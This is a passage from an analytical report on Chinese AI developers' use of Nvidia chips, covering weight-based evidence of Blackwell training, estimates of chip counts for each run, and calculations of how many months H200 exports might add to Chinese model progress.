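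H200s are less powerful than chips DeepSeek and Moonshot have evidently used. The two companies could still want H200s as extra capacity, or as a replacement if the November rule ends their access to Blackwells abroad. A developer that still trains on Hopper could add H200s to its existing clusters and run the same software.

### Smuggled or rented

The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. DePue says he cannot tell whether anyone broke export rules. The developers may have rented the chips abroad.

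The type of Blackwell chip is a weak clue to whether it was smuggled. According to Tom's Hardware's article on the smuggling reports, smugglers and their customers prefer eight-chip servers. B200s and B300s come in such servers, while Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in racks of 72 chips, which are harder to take apart and move. V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 could therefore fit the smuggling explanation better than the other models, but data centres abroad also have plenty of eight-chip servers.

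Kimi K3's match with the GB200 or GB300 is consistent with training on a rented cluster. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer that Moonshot had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). DeepSeek seems to have used at least two kinds of Blackwell system, because V4-Flash and V4-Pro match different groups. The official who spoke to Reuters in February had expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of American chips before releasing its model. If DeepSeek tried, it missed the starting values. Developers can easily avoid leaving this trace now that the method is public.

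### How many chips the runs needed

DePue estimated the computation used in each run from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight that the model uses on that token. A hypothetical model that uses 50 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴. At 35% of its peak FP8 speed, a B300 performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would finish the run in about 66 days.

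DePue also assumed that the chips ran at 35% of peak speed and that training took two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash). The H200 column shows his best estimates multiplied by 2.25, the FP8 ratio from IFP's server figures.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | H200s for the same FP8 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 4,500–6,750 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 4,500–5,600 |
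| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 2,500–3,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 2,250–3,400 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 1,100–1,350 |

Some articles give higher chip counts than the table. The Russian article has 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI models?* gives a total of about 12,000 chips for all five runs (range 7,000 to 22,000), whereas the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the group revised its report on 12 November, so the articles may rely on a different version. The Vanguard also reports that the group is not confident in its chip counts, because they depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the weights.

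In the only available check, DePue's formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. DeepSeek also disclosed using 2.788 million chip-hours, which implies that the run took about 57 days. Assuming a 75-day run for V4-Pro, the middle of DePue's estimates works out to the equivalent of about 9 million chip-hours on the same kind of chip, roughly three times as many as V3 used.

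Several Chinese internet companies each received roughly 10,000 H200s in 2026. At DePue's best estimate, that would have been enough for any one of these runs. Training all five at once would have taken about 15,000 to 21,000 H200s. A developer training entirely in FP4 would need three times as many H200s to keep up, or 13,500 to 20,250 for Kimi K3.

Renting chips was also affordable. At late November's American rental price for B300s, a training run the size of Kimi K3's (2,500 chips for 75 days) would cost around $32 million. But by DePue's best estimates, even the smallest of the five runs exceeds the November rule's limit of about 330 B300s.

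### Why developers need more than the final run

The five runs together used less than 1% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies have, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have plenty. Many commentators made a similar argument from efficiency after DeepSeek released V3, whose final run would have cost only about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Allen, a policy analyst who testified to the House science committee in 2025, saw some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the export controls failing. But he rejected the further claim that developers could build and serve strong models without huge numbers of advanced chips.

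Before the final run, a developer works out the model's design and data mixture by training many smaller models, most of which don't yield improvements. Some large runs fail and have to start again. The developer also needs chips for reinforcement learning, for generating artificial training data, and for serving users once the model is out. Unemployment Labs estimates that the clusters for the five final runs would cost more than half a billion dollars to buy, but that the developers' total spending on export-controlled chips is probably in the billions.

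If the final run took, for example, a tenth of the computing power Moonshot used for research and training over the same months, the company would have needed the equivalent of 45,000 to 67,500 H200s. Moonshot has not published the real share. Legal H200 sales to all Chinese companies in 2026 totaled between 30,000 and 130,000.

A small final run can also be a sign of a chip shortage. Developers size their models to the chips they can get, and a developer that expects to have 3,000 Blackwells for three months will not design a model that needs 30,000. The run sizes therefore show how much compute was enough to produce Kimi K3 or V4-Pro, but not what Moonshot and DeepSeek would have trained with more chips.

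National totals don't show this kind of shortage because the chips belong to many owners, and a large share of them are H20s or are busy serving customers. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba, among the largest buyers, warned in late November of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

### Training on Ascends and other Chinese chips

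Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often use Chinese chips for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. The only training on Chinese chips it lists is of small models or in the later stages of training large ones. Job postings are indirect evidence because they show which hardware a company wants its engineers to know, not how many chips it uses for each task.

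Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the best-documented user of Chinese chips. It says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion weights, entirely on them. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's model-sharing platform. Zhipu was the only notable developer it found that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. However, the newest Zhipu GLM model that DePue could analyze matches Hopper, so the company seems to have used Nvidia chips for at least some of its larger models.

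Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its language model LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large systems of chips designed specifically for AI. The phrase doesn't identify the manufacturer. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the published weights, which fits the claim but does not prove it. The pattern would also be missing if training had overwritten all the starting values, or if Meituan had generated those values with different software.

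Huawei has trained large models on its own chips. In 2025 its researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. Pretraining at that scale is therefore possible on Ascends, at least for the company that designs the chips and writes their software.

DeepSeek had more trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascends, but that it could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The match between V4 and Blackwell suggests that DeepSeek continued this split. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* cites a SemiAnalysis finding that DeepSeek designed part of V4's architecture to suit inference on Ascends.

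Unreliable chips are a bigger problem for training than for inference, because training needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. The chips exchange results at every weight update, so one failure can halt the whole cluster and force it to restart from the last saved copy of the model. In inference, each group of chips handles its own queries, and an operator can restart one group while the others keep running. An H200 is therefore worth more to DeepSeek than its rated speed implies, because DeepSeek can use it for training that it could not get done on Ascends.

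That may change as Huawei's hardware and software improve. The Korea Times reports that training on Chinese chips can still take more time and engineering, but that Huawei now expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

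## How many months extra chips are worth

The nearest thing to a published estimate in months is for losing overseas computing power, not gaining H200s. In late November 2026, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then appear around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally have come out in January 2027, which makes the delay about six months.

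One anonymous source passed on this expectation, and no published calculation supports it. It is also close to a worst case, because Moonshot rents its chips and prefers foreign providers. American officials decide on licences case by case, so a complete cut-off is not certain.

The same article describes a second delay, whose cause is less clear. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and the new American rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

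Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and warned that the gap could grow to nine. Those two or three extra months would come from export controls, immature Chinese chips and the distillation crackdown combined. McGuire looked at H200 exports specifically and estimated that three million H200s would exceed what China could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That estimate doesn't show how far the exports would advance Chinese models, because a country can be years behind in chip production but only months behind in models.

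### Converting computing power into months

A rough conversion is possible from the speed at which frontier training grows. Suppose the computing power used for frontier training grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* months it has grown by *g* to the power of *t*/12. If a developer's computing power suddenly rises by a factor *k*, the developer has made the equivalent of this many months of growth at once:

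months = 12 × ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If *g* is 5, a fivefold increase is worth 12 months and a doubling is worth 5.2.

The table applies the formula to four cases, using figures from earlier sections. The results are arithmetic, not forecasts by any of the sources.

| Change | *k* | Months if *g* = 5 | Months if *g* = 3 | Months if *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a 1.5x cost premium | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
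| Adding 890,000 H200s to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e inside China | 1.49 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Raising one year's additions 3.5-fold | 3.5 | 9.3 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| Adding 89,000 H200s to the 1.8 million | 1.05 | 0.4 (11 days) | 0.5 (16 days) | 0.8 (25 days) |

In the first case, the 1.5x premium is the extra cost of an H200 cluster over a B300 cluster, so removing it would mean selling China Blackwells at American prices rather than H200s. Legal H200s give a developer 8 to 37% more training speed than Ascend 910Cs for the same money. At *g* = 5, that gain is worth 17 days to ten weeks, but only to a developer limited by money rather than chips.

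The nine-month figure in the third case comes from the forecasts that exports at Washington's cap would add 250% to what China installs in a year. It would apply only if exports continued at that level and developers got no use out of chips they already owned. With Epoch AI's higher figure for Huawei's output, exports at the cap would only double what China installs that year, which would be worth 5.2 months.

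The last case is closest to what happened in 2026. The sales and delivery reports are consistent with deliveries of 30,000 to 130,000 chips, which are worth between 4 and 16 days at *g* = 5.

### Which growth rate to use

Fivefold annual growth in training compute is fast. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or 3.9-fold a year. But the estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, is only 6.6 × 10²⁵, which implies 1.6-fold annual growth since GPT-4. Epoch AI labels both 2025 estimates speculative.

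Growth in China also seems to have been slower than a factor of 5 a year. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used roughly three times as much computing power in its final training run as V3, which came out 16 months earlier. That is growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The Institute for Progress expected the computing power available to Chinese companies to grow from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100e by 2027, a factor of 1.9.

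The frontier's growth rate is the right one for estimating how much closer the chips would bring a Chinese developer to the American frontier. The growth rate of China's own stock is better for estimating how long the developer would otherwise have waited for the same computing power, because the chips would have come from that stock. On these estimates, 890,000 H200s would save Chinese developers about seven months of waiting but bring them only about three months closer to the frontier.

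Model comparisons have the same ambiguity. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese models will take to match today's best. Based on the trend lines, the backward-looking gap was 6.1 months when Kimi K3 came out. The forward-looking gap to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was longer, at 11 months, because Chinese models were improving more slowly on the index used.

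### A single batch of chips loses value

The formula gives the gain on the day the chips start running. If the rest of China's stock doubles in a year, 890,000 H200s add 25% to it instead of 49%. At *g* = 5, the gain shrinks from 3.0 months to 1.6, and after another such year it is under one month. To keep the gain at three months, Chinese buyers would need twice as many new chips each year.

Some of that loss happens before anyone can benefit from the chips. A buyer has to house, connect and test them, and then developing a frontier model takes months. If a year passes between delivery and the first model, the effect on that model is closer to 1.6 months than 3.0. The chips would be useful sooner if they went into an existing data centre or a cluster already running Hoppers.

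If access were lost permanently, the delay would instead grow with each release. If Moonshot's releases came every 12 months instead of every six, the second would be a year late and the third a year and a half. The expected delay for K4 alone would therefore understate the harm.

### Research, final runs and inference

The second and fourth cases assume that developers split new H200s between training and inference in the same proportion as their existing chips. Beijing reportedly requires companies to use H200s for training, which would make each chip add more to training than those cases assume. ChinaTalk estimates from demand that training accounts for about 23% of the chips Chinese companies need. If the same share of the 1.8 million H100e inside China is used for training, the training pool is about 410,000 H100e. Adding 89,000 H200s would expand that pool by 22%, which is worth six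 weeks at *g* = 5 instead of 11 days. Adding 890,000 would be worth almost nine months.

These are upper limits because a company that receives H200s for training can move its older training chips to inference. Its training pool then grows by less than the number of H200s it receives. Companies under pressure to serve customers have good reason to do this.

At the other extreme, all the H200s could go to inference. IAPS calculated that 100,000 of them could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, about as many users as OpenAI reported. That would matter greatly to DeepSeek's business but would speed up its training only indirectly, through revenue and user data.

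Developers divide their training chips between experiments and the final run that follows. By Unemployment Labs' best estimates, none of the 2026 models that match Blackwell needed more than a few thousand chips for its final run. A developer that already has enough chips for that would mostly use extra ones to run more experiments. More experiments help, but running twice as many doesn't necessarily produce a good design in half the time, because researchers have to see the results of one round before planning the next.

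The effect of extra computing power also depends on the stage of training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected limits on rented computing power to have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. He expected measures against distillation to affect some developers sooner, because they interfere with the post-training that improves a model between flagship releases. Consistent with this, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, while GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion, was late.

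### One developer or dozens

National totals also don't show which developers get the chips. For a developer with 50,000 H100e, a made-up but plausible number, 10,000 H200s would add 20% to its computing power, worth 1.4 months at *g* = 5. Several Chinese internet companies each received roughly that many. If the same developer received all 89,000, the gain would be 7.6 months. The gap between the countries usually means the gap between their best models, so concentrating the chips in one strong developer would shorten it more than dividing them among several.

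China's AI chips have tended to be divided among many developers and uses. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman calculated in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make that year could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations annually, about 20 times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. They still thought Ascends were unlikely to be used to train leading models, because dozens of developers shared the chips, a substantial part went to inference, and large Huawei clusters had historically achieved only a small fraction of their peak speed.

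Changes in chip supply also affect some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. H200s inside China would most help a company about to lose access to Blackwells it rents abroad.

### Better methods

Developers improve their models with better designs, data and training methods as well as more chips. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that advancing the frontier takes more and more computing power, while the amount needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time.

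Better methods make extra chips worth fewer months. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. If the computing power used at the frontier also grows fivefold each year, the frontier advances as if computing power had grown 15-fold. The denominator in the formula becomes ln(15) instead of ln(5), so each value in the *g* = 5 column falls by about 40%. The 890,000 H200s would be worth 1.8 months and the 89,000 about a week.

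That adjustment ignores the chips needed to develop better methods. Developers find these methods by running experiments, and a developer with more chips can run more. If a shortage of experiments is holding Chinese developers back, H200s would improve their methods as well as their final training runs, and the adjustment would be too large. But Chinese developers can also adopt methods published anywhere, which takes few chips.

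### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models were on average seven months behind the best American ones, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale.

Several estimates besides Ahmed's cover 2026. DeepSeek assessed V4 in its own technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested V4-Pro on its own benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). NDTV reported on a study by CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The figures from scaling01 use both the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and the ECI.

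| Source | Chinese model | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 3–6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | about 8 |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, preliminary ECI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI, in Ahmed | GLM-5.3 | November 2026 | 6–7 |

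The choice of benchmarks explains much of the spread. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some private ones that developers could not have trained for. V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming test and 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, V4-Pro appeared to be only about two months behind.

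Independent indexes have their own biases. scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and that developers can train for such tasks directly. Chinese models were on course to overtake American ones on that index in late 2027, but were not on course to catch up on the ECI. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* also judged that Zhipu's model was probably narrower than its best American rivals. In cybersecurity, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

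The measured lag is also smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, after new American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American developers also use their models internally before releasing them, so release dates make those models look newer than they are. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its announcement.

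Converting scores into months adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, had been on average eight ECI points and four months behind closed ones. But at the frontier's average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI put at 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The two estimates can differ because progress comes in jumps, so soon after a jump a follower can be many points behind but only a few months behind. Percentage gaps are even harder to convert into months. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart, but that figure doesn't show how long closing the gap would take.

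It is unclear whether the lag is growing. CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, while the UK institute estimated that the lag had shrunk from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the lag had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. A two-month change in either direction, about what 890,000 H200s might cause, would be hard to detect when the estimates disagree this much.

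### A small lag and a large gap in chips

The lag is much smaller than the formula predicts from the gap in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That sevenfold gap should put Chinese models about 15 months behind at *g* = 5, or about 22 months at *g* = 3. A seven-month lag would correspond to a gap of only 2.6 times at *g* = 5.

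The mismatch is even larger for individual models. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's training computation and came out three months later. It scored 145 on the ECI against GPT-5's 150, a difference of about four months at the average pace, while the formula would have predicted 20 months. Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much computation as K2 Thinking and scored only two points more.

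One explanation is that computing power matters less than the formula implies, at least for a follower, who knows which ideas have worked and can skip many failed experiments. With the illustrative threefold yearly improvement in methods, a sevenfold gap gives a lag of almost nine months, close to CAISI's estimate. If this is the full explanation, extra H200s would change little.

Distillation could also explain the small lag, even if chips are very important. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. American security agencies made similar accusations that month. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited changes to the model's design. How much distillation helps is unknown. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved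 faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, but listed ordinary catching up, training for the benchmarks and luck as possible explanations alongside distillation.

Distilled data can replace some of the experiments and synthetic data that developers would otherwise need chips to produce. If American companies block distillation, Chinese developers will have to do more of that work themselves, and H200s will become more valuable to them. A Chinese developer that wanted to overtake American models would also need its own research, because copying a model's answers does little to help a developer that is already ahead of it.

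Another possibility is that the chip gap has not yet had its effect. Models released in 2026 reflect data centres and experiments from one or two years earlier, and the largest American clusters have grown very quickly since. The lag could then widen in 2027 even with no further change in China's chip supply. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that it could also widen because American developers use their own AI systems to speed up research.

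These explanations can all be true at once, and the size of the lag alone isn't enough to tell how much each one matters. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be with more chips or fewer, so a lag of only months doesn't support the common argument that export controls must have failed.

### The controls as an experiment

In a good natural experiment, a policy changes the chip supply for some developers but not for similar ones. The American controls since 2022 don't meet this standard because they applied to every Chinese developer at once, and no other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison.

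The export controls also took effect gradually and incompletely, since Chinese companies could buy H800s at first and later smuggled chips or rented them abroad. A stable lag over those years is therefore weak evidence about what a real cut in computing power would do.

Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without controls, the Chinese companies could not have bought as many chips as their American competitors.

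AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that chip restrictions did not prevent Chinese developers from producing highly competitive models, though they may have made it harder to offer those models to many users. At least one delay is documented. DeepSeek postponed a model because its attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips failed, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). But Chinese officials had encouraged the attempt, so the American controls were not the only cause.

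Statistical studies have so far measured outcomes other than how many months extra chips are worth. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, measured how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States. They also found that Chinese research shifted towards compression and other ways to save computing power after the 2022 controls. Scarcity may have improved Chinese methods, which would offset part of the controls' effect, but a change in research topics doesn't show that models improved. Chinese policy was also promoting open-source software in the same years.

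The effect of legal H200 sales is hard to measure because few chips arrived, and most came too late to have much influence on models released in 2026. The November rule on foreign data centres is a better test because it came suddenly and should hurt some developers more than others. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down in 2027 while developers with more hardware in China do not, a lack of computing power is a likely reason. Another possible reason is that American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time and named Moonshot and Alibaba among the suspects. The rule also has a 90-day grace period, so the first models trained entirely under it may not appear until late 2027.
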